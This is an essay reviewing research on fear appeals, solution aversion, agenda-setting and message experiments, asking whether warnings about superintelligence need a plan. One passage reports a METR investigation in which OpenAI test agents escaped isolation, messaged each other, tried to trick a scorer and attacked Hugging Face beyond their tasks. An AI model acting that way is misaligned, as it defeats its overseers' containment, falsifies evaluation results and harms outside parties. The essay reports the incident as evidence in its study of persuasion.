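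None of these readers received an alignment plan. The model requires only an action that people believe would help, not a complete solution. Witte's main example was AIDS, which had no cure in 1995, and condoms only lower the chance of infection. She also advises officials to admit when they don't know how large a risk is and to offer steps that would make harm less likely or less severe.

The model does give some support to the commenter in the 2023 exchange, who dismissed measures that would only delay extinction. Efficacy has to outweigh threat, and few threats are more severe than extinction, so a listener may well conclude that delaying it by a year is useless. Advocates who ask for a delay should therefore explain how they would use it.

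### How well the model fits AI

People can use condoms or sunscreen on their own, but nobody can prevent superintelligence alone. For AI, most of the relevant efficacy is therefore collective, meaning the belief that enough people acting together could succeed. A voter may be able to write to a legislator but think it pointless because nobody else will. Many people who accept that AI is dangerous also think the danger is a long way off, and Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) note in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* that there is less evidence for the model when the threat is distant.

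A bigger difference is that Witte counts as failures some reactions that a political campaign would welcome. In the model, people who live beside a nuclear reactor and protest angrily are controlling their fear. Witte also quotes a local activist who said "I stayed in it because I got so angry" as an example of someone reacting emotionally to a threat. A warning about AI that makes people furious with AI companies may fail by Witte's standard and still produce the pressure that advocates want. The avoidance and denial that the model also predicts would still harm a campaign.

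When Witte tested the score on two groups of students, of 40 and 146 people, the differences were mostly in the predicted direction but often not statistically significant. Because the score is standardized within a group, a large share of the group will usually come out negative, however calm or frightened everyone is. The score can therefore show which readers are closer to giving up than others, but not whether a whole audience has passed the critical point.

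In *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*, Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) used a version of the formula without the standardizing step. Of the 121 smokers they interviewed, 84% had negative scores, which should have meant that they were avoiding the subject, but smokers with negative scores were more likely to intend to quit. Gould and colleagues think this is because nearly everyone rated the threat so highly. They also mention the researcher Lucy Popova's criticism that subtraction can give the same score to someone who rates both threat and efficacy high and someone who rates both low, even though the second person may not care at all.

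The results for smokers are easier to understand when Gould and colleagues separate threat from efficacy. Smokers who scored high on both were significantly more likely to intend to quit, as the model predicts. Those who scored high on threat but low on efficacy showed no such tendency, but they weren't especially prone to denial. Denial was most common among smokers who scored low on both. This is one small survey, but it suggests that a frightening warning without a convincing remedy may just fail to prompt action, rather than drive people into denial.

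The advice to tell people what they can do has better support than the theory behind it. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, report wide agreement that such information helps, but they also cite a review that concluded no existing explanation of fear appeals fits the evidence. Some researchers attribute disappointing results for AI messages to people avoiding reminders of death, which would be a form of fear control.

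### When people dislike the remedy

In Witte's model, people deny a danger because they see no good way to avert it. Campbell and Kay (2014) propose in *Solution Aversion* that people also become skeptical of a problem when its usual remedy conflicts with their values. Troy Campbell said in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) that the remedy can be "more immediately threatening than the problem."

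In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then about a policy to deal with it. For some participants, the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation. For others, it relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. The policy had no bearing on whether the forecast was right, but only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs were the same with either policy.

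Campbell and Kay found something similar among liberals when they asked about violent home break-ins. The Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that liberals were much more concerned about intruders after reading that gun control would reduce the violence than after reading that it would increase it. The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, and the researchers called for larger samples.

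The climate result shows that a disliked remedy persuaded Republicans less than a welcome one. This suggests that an unattractive plan for AI could persuade people less than no plan. People who dislike regulation may hear a demand for strict international controls and decide that the danger must be exaggerated. But both groups of Republicans read about a policy, so the result doesn't show how a warning with no remedy would have done.

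Leaving the remedy out of a warning may not help much if people already associate one with the problem. Campbell and Kay blame part of Republicans' skepticism about climate change on the most widely discussed environmental solutions, and a Republican who reads a climate warning can probably guess that regulation comes next. AI may be different because many people have no idea what governments would have to do to prevent superintelligence. A warning could therefore get a fairer hearing now than after the parties have taken sides over the remedies, which would be a reason to warn people early. The advantage wouldn't last, because advocates have to name a remedy eventually.

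When people who warn about AI risk also propose a policy, they might choose one that fits the audience. Aaron Kay told Duke University that researchers can use solution aversion to predict both which problems people will deny and who will deny them. Free-market conservatives might be more willing to believe a warning that came with a proposal to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In a Niskanen Center interview about climate policy, the political scientist Megan Mullin discussed research suggesting that debating the policy before the science might help. This is close to the view that a plan has to come first, and it concerns whether people believe a warning, which is where that view otherwise looks weakest. But the plan here is a policy that the listener could accept. An alignment plan would help only insofar as it made drastic policies unnecessary.

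Solution aversion also complicates Witte's advice. A strict prohibition on superintelligence might persuade one reader that there is a way out and give another a reason to doubt the danger. The second reader might agree that the prohibition would work and dislike it for that reason, perhaps because they have invested in AI companies or hope that AI will cure a disease.

### Problems, policies and politics

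Lawmakers may react to frightening news much as other people do, but they also have limited time and hundreds of other problems to consider. In 1984, John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the American federal government, tried to explain why officials take up some problems and ignore the rest. His account is still widely used. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), for example, offers policymakers strategies that depend on the state of the problem, the policy and the politics.

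These are Kingdon's three "streams". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon saw the streams as developing separately, so a solution can exist long before anyone has noticed the problem it will solve. He rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options, and officials then pick the best one.

The problem stream consists of whatever officials are worried about. Their attention often follows a sudden change. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that 10% unemployment attracts little notice where it is always 10%, but a jump from 6% to 10% gets noticed. A disaster can also draw officials' attention, though Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold it unless the event confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". This suggests that early warnings about AI could be useful even if officials seem to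 ignore them, because officials who have heard a warning are more likely to see a later accident as part of a larger danger.

In the policy stream, specialists, legislative staff and interest groups develop proposals. They write papers, hold hearings, meet for lunch and revise their ideas until other specialists find them acceptable, a process Kingdon calls softening up. A proposal has a better chance if it would work in practice, fits the values of the people who have to approve it, and doesn't cost too much. This process can take years, so making a treaty on superintelligence familiar and acceptable to officials is slow even if drafting it is quick.

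The politics stream determines whether officials have a motive and an opportunity to act. It includes elections, pressure from interest groups, and politicians' sense of the national mood. Zahariadis has studied public fear as a form of national mood and treats it mainly as something that blocks policies. If that holds for AI, a frightened public might more easily stop a government from subsidizing superintelligence than get a complicated treaty adopted.

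Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet during a "window of opportunity". These windows may close quickly, and most close before anyone can use them. According to Mallinson (2024), an item reaches the government's decision agenda only when the streams join. Kingdon writes that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

Kingdon thought it was too late to start developing proposals once politicians had become interested, which is very close to Ras1513's complaint about the lack of preparation before ChatGPT. To those who say that early preparation goes stale, he could reply that specialists keep revising their proposals while they wait.

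Kingdon's account supports having a policy plan ready at the moment of decision, but advocates can speak up earlier, because a problem can get attention before anyone has a policy for it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may keep rising only when policymakers know that a solution exists. A minister who hears that AI could cause extinction might be alarmed for a week and then go back to problems that the ministry knows how to handle. If this is common, the lack of a plan lowers the priority policymakers give to AI risk, as well as limiting what they can do about it.

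The solution that keeps a minister interested needn't be an alignment plan, since governments could enforce a prohibition on superintelligence without one. Under Kingdon's test of feasibility, the missing alignment plan counts only against proposals to build superintelligence safely. The test also has exceptions. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a study of China in which a proposal that the bureaucracy could not carry out in the usual way attracted the outside attention needed to change entrenched rules.

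The main weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. If a law passes, a window must have been open, and if it fails, perhaps the window was too small or the advocates lacked skill. Cairney and Zahariadis acknowledge this criticism and try to make the theory easier to test. They hypothesize, for example, that an issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if skilled advocates use an open window to show officials that an available and well-regarded policy would solve it. A fair test would identify a window, such as an election, in advance and compare issues that had a ready policy with issues that did not.

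The table gives each theory's predictions for a warning about AI. Campbell and Kay studied belief, so the entries for priority and action in their row are inferences from their findings.

| Theory | Belief | Priority | Action | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended parallel process model (Witte) | People who see no way to avert the danger may deny it | They avoid the subject unless they think something would help | They support a demand if they believe it would help, even without an alignment plan | Frightened people who think nothing would help act as readily as frightened people who trust the remedy |
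| Solution aversion (Campbell and Kay) | People doubt the danger if they dislike the remedy they associate with it | They rank it low because they doubt it | They oppose the remedy and may dismiss the warning too | Opponents of regulation believe the warning equally, whichever remedy comes with it |
| Multiple streams (Kingdon) | Officials can recognize the danger before anyone has a policy | Their attention tends to fade if they know of no workable policy | They adopt major measures when a prepared policy meets attention and a political motive | Officials stay focused on problems for years with no policy in sight, or regularly adopt major measures that nobody had prepared |

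## Experiments on warnings about health and climate

Witte's model predicts that a frightening warning works best when people believe in a remedy. The obvious test would give some people a warning with a remedy and others the same warning without one. Experiments on health and climate change come closest to this test, though in some of the best-known ones everyone got a remedy and only the fear or the instructions varied.

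### Tetanus shots, vaccines and bad habits

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported that the mildest of their warnings about dental hygiene worked best, which gave psychologists at the time good reason to think frightening people was a mistake. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* mentions several successful replications, but also work by Insko and his colleagues in which more frightening messages did better.

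In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) varied fear and instructions separately while trying to persuade Yale students to get tetanus shots, which the university's health center gave for free. Anecdote, a business blog that retells the experiment, describes two booklets, one with a dispassionate account of the disease and one with a dramatic account. Some students received a specific plan for getting the shot, while others got only a general recommendation. The frightening material gave students a better opinion of the shot and a stronger intention to get it. But students with a specific plan were significantly more likely to get the shot, and extra fear made no difference to that.

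The researchers recommended a working vaccine to every student, so the experiment did not test warnings about a danger without a remedy, and it is not evidence that a warning needs a solution. The specific plan only made the vaccine easier to get. For AI, the nearest equivalent is telling a worried voter which legislator to call and which bill to mention. The plan also had no effect by itself, because students had to be at least somewhat alarmed before they would follow it.

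Researchers still disagree about what fear does when a message offers no remedy, and Moussaoui and colleagues describe both sides. Supporters of fear appeals cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and others, which statistically pooled results from 248 samples with about 27,000 people. It found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Messages worked better with a remedy but still worked on average without one, and Tannenbaum's group identified no circumstances in which fear backfired.

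Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2013. They counted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and recorded what people did afterwards. Just six qualified, and in those, a more threatening message changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Kok and his collaborators have since argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

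Both analyses could be right, because they measured different things. Tannenbaum's group combined attitudes, intentions and behavior, while Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked only at behavior. Fear without a remedy might change people's attitudes and intentions but not their behavior, much as fear changed the Yale students' intentions more than their visits to the health center. If so, the lack of an alignment plan would hinder efforts to get people to act on AI risk more than efforts to get them to believe in it. Six experiments are too few to settle this, though.

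Moussaoui and colleagues ran a more direct test with an online Red Cross course about heart disease, cancer and other illnesses linked to bad habits. Their 230 participants, mostly from Mexico, smoked, drank too much, ate badly or rarely exercised. One group watched only videos about the harm these habits cause. The other two also learned that the diseases were preventable and got practical advice, such as how to judge a serving of vegetables or do a squat. One of these groups got this material before the videos and the other got it after. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they intended to change their habits, or even in how much they believed changing would help.

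The experiment was big enough to detect a medium-sized difference but could have missed a small one. A simpler explanation for the result is that people who saw only the frightening videos already had a remedy in mind, since nearly every adult knows that smokers should quit and that exercise is healthy. Almost every experiment on the subject has this problem, which makes leaving out the remedy look less harmful than it might be for a danger nobody knows how to avoid.

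A warning can also fail when people can get a well-tested remedy in an afternoon. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 studies, each about a disease with a vaccine. Of the 38 that measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, only 18 found that frightening messages significantly raised intentions, and another four found a negligible or negative effect. Results were better for attitudes toward vaccination, with nine of 13 studies finding a significant effect. Counting significant results is a crude way to combine studies, though, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

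Limbu and Huhmann also found that frightening messages raised intentions in 87.5% of the Chinese studies but 33.3% of the American ones. A message tested on Americans may therefore work differently in China, which matters to anyone who wants both countries to join a treaty on superintelligence.

### Climate warnings that end with a solution

A small experiment on climate change best fits the claim about plans. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested how people respond to dire predictions about global warming. They first asked students at the University of California, Berkeley, about their politics, their skepticism about global warming, and whether they thought the world was just. The students then read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions,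 such as new technology for reducing carbon emissions.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* reports that students who read a text with an apocalyptic ending became more skeptical about global warming. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in it and had more faith that science could solve it.

Feinberg and Willer explain this by just-world beliefs, the view many people hold that the world is fair, orderly and stable. A forecast in which children suffer terribly for emissions they didn't cause contradicts that view. A reader can give up the view or doubt the forecast, and doubting the forecast is easier. When the article offers a solution, the children may be all right, and the reader can accept the danger and still believe the world is fair.

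In a second experiment, the researchers had some volunteers unscramble sentences about justice, to make them think of the world as just. All the volunteers then watched a video that showed children in danger to represent the threat to future generations. Those who had unscrambled the justice sentences became more skeptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. This result supports the explanation, but the experiment didn't test whether a solution helps, because the researchers varied only the sentences.

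Research on just-world beliefs supports the commenter in the 2023 exchange better than Witte's model does. Witte's remedy is an action that the audience can take, alone or with others, but the students who read about new carbon technology only had to think that somebody might fix the problem. If people react to AI in the same way, an alignment plan could make them more willing to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, even though most of them could do nothing to carry it out. There would then be some evidence for the claim that people will doubt the danger until somebody has a technical solution, which the comparison with incurable diseases had made look implausible.

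That evidence is weak. Feinberg and Willer later helped plan a much larger replication, with 6,860 people. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) wrote that the original experiments had too few participants to give a reliable answer. They also summarized the 2011 finding more narrowly than the news coverage had, saying that only among people who strongly believed in a just world did solutions reduce skepticism and hopeless endings increase it.

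*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Feinberg and Willer, has since reported five replication studies with 3,216 participants. The studies covered three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that any of them persuades people. The abstract doesn't name the three strategies, so it doesn't show that the solution ending failed to replicate. Basing a communication strategy on the 2011 result would be unwise until a large replication clearly confirms it.

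Voelkel and colleagues then tested the ten most-cited climate messages in a single study of 13,544 Americans. Because this was a registered report, the journal had accepted the design before the researchers knew the results, so they couldn't drop messages that failed. Six of the ten changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes.

If a famous message moves opinion by four points at best, adding a paragraph about a solution is unlikely to make an unpersuasive warning persuasive. A real plan might have other advantages over many years, such as attracting experts and giving politicians something to defend, but a short experiment can't detect those.

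The megastudy also gives little support for choosing a different message for each party. Persuasiveness varied little between Republicans and Democrats, although some theories predict that targeted messages will work much better on one side. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, whose work on solution aversion suggests fitting the remedy to the audience, also co-wrote this paper. The researchers couldn't say much about why the successful messages worked, because the strongest ones changed several beliefs and feelings at once.

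Another experiment casts doubt on people's ability to predict which warnings will fail. For *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025), Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues asked 795 people how each of 60 real news articles about climate change would affect a skeptical reader. Climate advocates expected no change, and skeptics expected readers like themselves to become more skeptical. The researchers then recruited 1,000 American skeptics. Two-thirds read one of the climate articles, and the rest read about space exploration or education. The climate articles raised concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Only the strongest skeptics reacted with negative emotions, and those were mild.

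The commenter who wrote that communication without a plan would "be hard and feel bad" made the same kind of prediction. Advocates who expect the public to reject a warning may be too pessimistic, and they won't find out if they never give it. The articles changed skeptics' minds more easily than expected, but they didn't change the skeptics' overall support for climate policies, their intentions to live differently or their donations. Policy support did rise among the weaker skeptics.

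### What raised climate activism

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in 63 countries, which suggested that the best message depends on its goal. Messages that provoked negative emotions did the most to make people share climate information online. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation did the most for policy support, and nothing persuaded people to do a tedious task that would get trees planted. Madalina Vlasceanu, who worked on both experiments, told Anthropocene Magazine (*The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences*, 2024) that it helps to talk to uncertain people about local disasters, their children's future and the usefulness of collective action. Her advice combines the threat with a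 reason to think that people can do something about it.

Goldwert and colleagues wanted to know what turns people into activists. They invited other researchers to submit messages, had a panel of experts rank them, and tested 17 on 31,324 Americans. Each message took about five minutes. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Participants could then, among other things, sign up for newsletters, commit to marching, sign a petition, write to their representative, or donate the team's money to a climate group. The team combined these actions into scores for public, political and financial activism.

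The table compares eight of the messages with the knot video. The descriptions and numbers come from Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*.

| Message | What participants read, watched or did | Public activism (points) | Political activism (points) | Financial activism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Learned that activism works, and that it brings happiness and friendship | +10 | +6 | +6 |
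| Sacred landscapes | Saw pollution and climate change spoiling national parks, and wrote about keeping them pure | +8 | +5 | +6 |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | Read frightening forecasts, who would suffer unfairly, and possible solutions | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Growing anger | Learned that more and more Americans are angry about inaction | +6 | +4 | +3 |
| Starving birds | Read about migrating birds falling from the sky, and suggested remedies of their own | +5 | +3 | +5 |
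| Climate policies | Watched a video about three policies and answered questions on it | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Side benefits | Read that climate action brings jobs, growth and better health | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Shared guilt | Read about America's responsibility for past emissions | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The climate policies video came closest to offering a plan. It explained a ban on new combustion-engine cars by 2030, a carbon tax that would fund equal cash transfers to American adults, and a green infrastructure program. In earlier research, the same video had increased Americans' support for the carbon tax by a third of a standard deviation. In this experiment, it had no detectable effect on political or financial activism. Explaining a plan may therefore increase support for it without leading people to act on it.

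The video may have failed for other reasons. The petition was about methane, which the three policies didn't mention, and some participants may have disliked the idea of banning new gasoline cars. But the result counts against the idea that a detailed policy plan will mobilize the public by itself.

Participants who received the most successful message answered whether sharing a video or donating to activist groups could help, and those who said no were told they were wrong. They learned how the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group, had helped to advance the Inflation Reduction Act, then recalled or imagined making friends through climate activism. The message didn't explain how to stop climate change. Witte would count much of what it conveyed as efficacy, but this was confidence in political pressure, which people can have before they agree on a technical solution.

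The message about sacred landscapes did almost as well, with no significant difference on any of the three scores. It made people feel disgust and loss, and it urged them to stop polluting and protect the parks, but it gave them no policies and little reason to think they would succeed. The message about starving birds left participants to work out the remedy for themselves, yet it still raised all three scores. So people can respond to a warning that doesn't include a plan, at least when they already have some idea of what to do.

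The argument that anger can drive politics also gets some support. Learning that other Americans were increasingly angry raised political activism by four points, although this message also mentioned that cities were responding to public pressure. Participants who read about jobs, growth and better health, the benefits a positive vision might emphasize, were no more active than those who learned to tie knots.

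Goldwert and colleagues also analyzed letters to representatives separately, since these took more effort and the researchers delivered them. The supplement's estimates imply that about 41% of the control group wrote one. The most successful message overall raised this to only about 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. The message that combined threat, injustice and solutions raised it to about 46%, and one that presented environmental protection as patriotic to about 47%. The most uplifting message may therefore not be the best one for advocates who mainly want voters to contact politicians, though these comparisons were exploratory and need repeating.

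### Efficacy with and without good feelings

Since the most successful message combined two ideas, Goldwert and Vlasceanu ran a follow-up experiment with 1,986 Americans to separate their effects. One group learned that climate activism works. Another thought about the happiness and friendship it can bring. A third did both, a fourth did both along with a writing exercise, and a control group watched the knot video.

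The two parts together raised willingness to join a climate march by 8.5 points out of 100. The estimates imply gains of only about two points for each part alone, too little to distinguish from chance. Willingness to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels rose by 4.3 points with information about efficacy alone and by 7.7 with both parts. Believing that action works seems to help, and to help more when taking part also sounds enjoyable.

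The 2023 commenter thought that communicating without a good plan would feel bad. In these experiments, people felt good because they were working with others toward a goal, and the researchers didn't need a complete solution to produce that feeling.

The headline figure of 10 points probably overstates what a real campaign would achieve. The message recommended several of the activities that the researchers offered a few minutes later, so some participants may simply have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People also dropped out of the survey at different rates, about 39% in the control group and about 27% in the group that saw the winning message. Depending on who left, the true effect on public activism could be anywhere between 1 and 15 points, according to the supplement. Among people who finished and gave their demographic details, adjusting for age, party and other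 characteristics reduced the estimates to 7 points for public activism and 3 for political activism.

The researchers also don't know how long the effects last. Only about a quarter of participants answered a second survey two weeks later, and it found no differences between the groups that had seen messages and the control group. With so few responses, the survey could have missed remaining effects. A campaign against superintelligence might need people to stay active for years, so it would be risky to assume that five minutes of encouragement is enough.

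### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference from AI risk is that the health and climate warnings were about problems with known remedies. Doctors had a tetanus vaccine in 1965, and most people who have heard of climate change have also heard that cutting emissions would help. Participants whose warning didn't mention a remedy could usually think of one themselves. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so these experiments can't show how people respond to a danger that seems to have no solution.

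People who think governments could ban superintelligence won't see AI as a threat without a solution, and the results on collective efficacy apply best to them. People who think the only hope is to make superintelligence safe are in a worse position than the students who read Feinberg and Willer's apocalyptic ending. The article's other ending described possible solutions to global warming, but no researcher has a plan for making superintelligence safe.

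Experts also agree more about tetanus and climate change than about AI. One of Goldwert and colleagues' messages mentioned that 97% of scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change. An honest message about AI would have to admit that researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it. That disagreement might lead listeners to discount both the warning and the remedy, so an AI message built on the same principles could have smaller effects.

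AI campaigners would also find it harder to copy the most successful message honestly. That message described a law that climate activists had helped to advance after decades of organizing. Campaigns against superintelligence are much younger and have fewer victories to describe. Any gains from telling people that activism works could easily be lost if the next few campaigns fail.

The hopeful ending in Feinberg and Willer's 2011 experiment raises a similar problem. They could truthfully tell students that new technology might reduce carbon emissions, because engineers already knew several ways to do it. The only solution a truthful article about AI could offer today is a way to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence.

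## Message tests and surveys on AI risk

Experiments on tetanus and climate change provide only weak evidence of how people respond to a warning about superintelligence. Several groups have tested messages about AI itself, and pollsters have asked Americans about it many times. Most of the tests compare different dangers, or different evidence for them, so they are of limited help in judging whether a warning needs a plan.

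### The lowest-ranked warning

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 short messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs came first and existential risk came last, which is the most discouraging result for people who want to talk about extinction.

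The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A simple score for a message is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling minus the share in which they picked it as least compelling. For example, a message that people picked as most compelling in 300 of its 1,000 appearances and least compelling in 200 would score +10%.

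This method stops people from calling everything very persuasive, which they often do when they rate messages one at a time. But it only compares the messages with each other, so the ranking could be the same whether all 18 would get people to call a legislator or none would. The study is therefore good evidence that Americans find warnings about jobs more motivating than warnings about extinction, but much weaker evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme. The respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and the climate skeptics in Tohidi and colleagues' experiment were bad at predicting how people like them would react to an article.

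Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid the subject of extinction because it reminds them that they will die. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing whatever reminded them. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then drives most of them away. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

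The explanation doesn't fit their own results very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though it's hard to think about such weapons without thinking about death. Messages about children did better, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit, then rose after news coverage of Raine's death.

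Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic to them. The other is that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers say *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because many viewers had lived through the Second World War. If that's right, people engage less with extinction by AI because it is unfamiliar, and advocates can do more about that than about people's fear of death.

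The lack of a remedy is another possible explanation, but the test provides little evidence about it. The tactics that Trippenbach and colleagues describe are stating a risk, appealing to consensus, pointing to what other people think and telling a vivid story, none of which offers a solution. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This hints that even the most motivating theme may need a demand attached to it.

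The researchers recommend campaigning on jobs and children first. They hope the public will then support laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and mandatory testing before release. They admit that such a campaign might stall after a small win, like an age limit on chatbots. Advocates who follow this advice arguably need a policy plan more than those who warn about extinction, because they have to know in advance which child safety laws would also help with superintelligence.

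### How catastrophe became plausible

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which people responded to warnings about catastrophe. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

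The most successful script began with problems people already knew about, such as lost jobs and harm to children. It moved on to catastrophic risks, including the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humanity, and ended with six measures:

- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents
- companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
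- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips
- states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing
- citizens would have more say over data centers

In the July groups, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of these measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. The result is less helpful to advocates of a ban on superintelligence. Someone can support a kill switch because they dislike AI companies, but they would need a much stronger reason to support stopping those companies from building their main product.

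The July script tried to make catastrophe believable by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Details of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public before the August groups met, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to read the agents' messages and reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had tasks that were accidentally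 impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Most people in the August groups had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect": participants stopped treating future dangers as fearmongering and began comparing them to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The story contains no solution and, if anything, makes the problem look harder, because one of the best-resourced companies in the world could not keep its agents apart. It still made people more willing to believe the warning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people won't believe it until there is an alignment plan.

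The two rounds are only loosely comparable, however, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Because the script led up to the six measures, the groups didn't show how people would react to the Hugging Face story with no remedy after it.

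Conservative participants accepted the specific measures more readily than "more regulation", as Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion would suggest. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared, as J.D. Vance did, that nothing would stop China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. These objections are all complaints about a policy plan or requests for a better one. Engagious doesn't report anyone objecting that scientists don't know how to align superintelligence.

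Engagious also tested a script in favor of rapid AI development, with promises about health, longevity, food and economic growth. Participants didn't believe many of the promises. This should reassure advocates who worry that a warning without a positive vision will lose to AI companies' optimistic message, although the companies could presumably write a more persuasive script than a firm that was also testing the case against them.

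### Hearing the whole argument

A short message can't explain why training might produce an AI with the wrong aims. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who heard a longer explanation at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke about his book for roughly 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

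Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change sound bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but the pattern fits Alfour's view that many people are unworried because nobody has explained the danger to them.

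The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, without a comparison group.

The survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a policy plan shouldn't have affected their answers much. An alignment plan would have mattered more, but in the opposite direction from what the 2023 commenter had in mind. A sensible listener would give a lower estimate of the danger if researchers had a reliable way to control superintelligence.

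Noah Wilson tested much shorter material, giving 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. About 80% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty of the readers were his friends and family. He had no control group, and he asked people directly how the text had changed their views, which invites them to report a change. A story about gradually losing control to AI did best and an explanation of why AI systems take their goals too literally did worst, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

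One of Wilson's texts, which described expert opinion about AI risk, happened to mention a remedy because it included the open letter that called for a six-month pause. It ranked between the best and worst texts.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, is a useful corrective to both studies. The group asked people how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or powerless, showed them one of eleven arguments, including a control, and asked again. In the first survey, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. An argument for a danger may not make people more worried about it, let alone produce the large effects that Wilson's readers reported.

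### Belief has grown faster than priority

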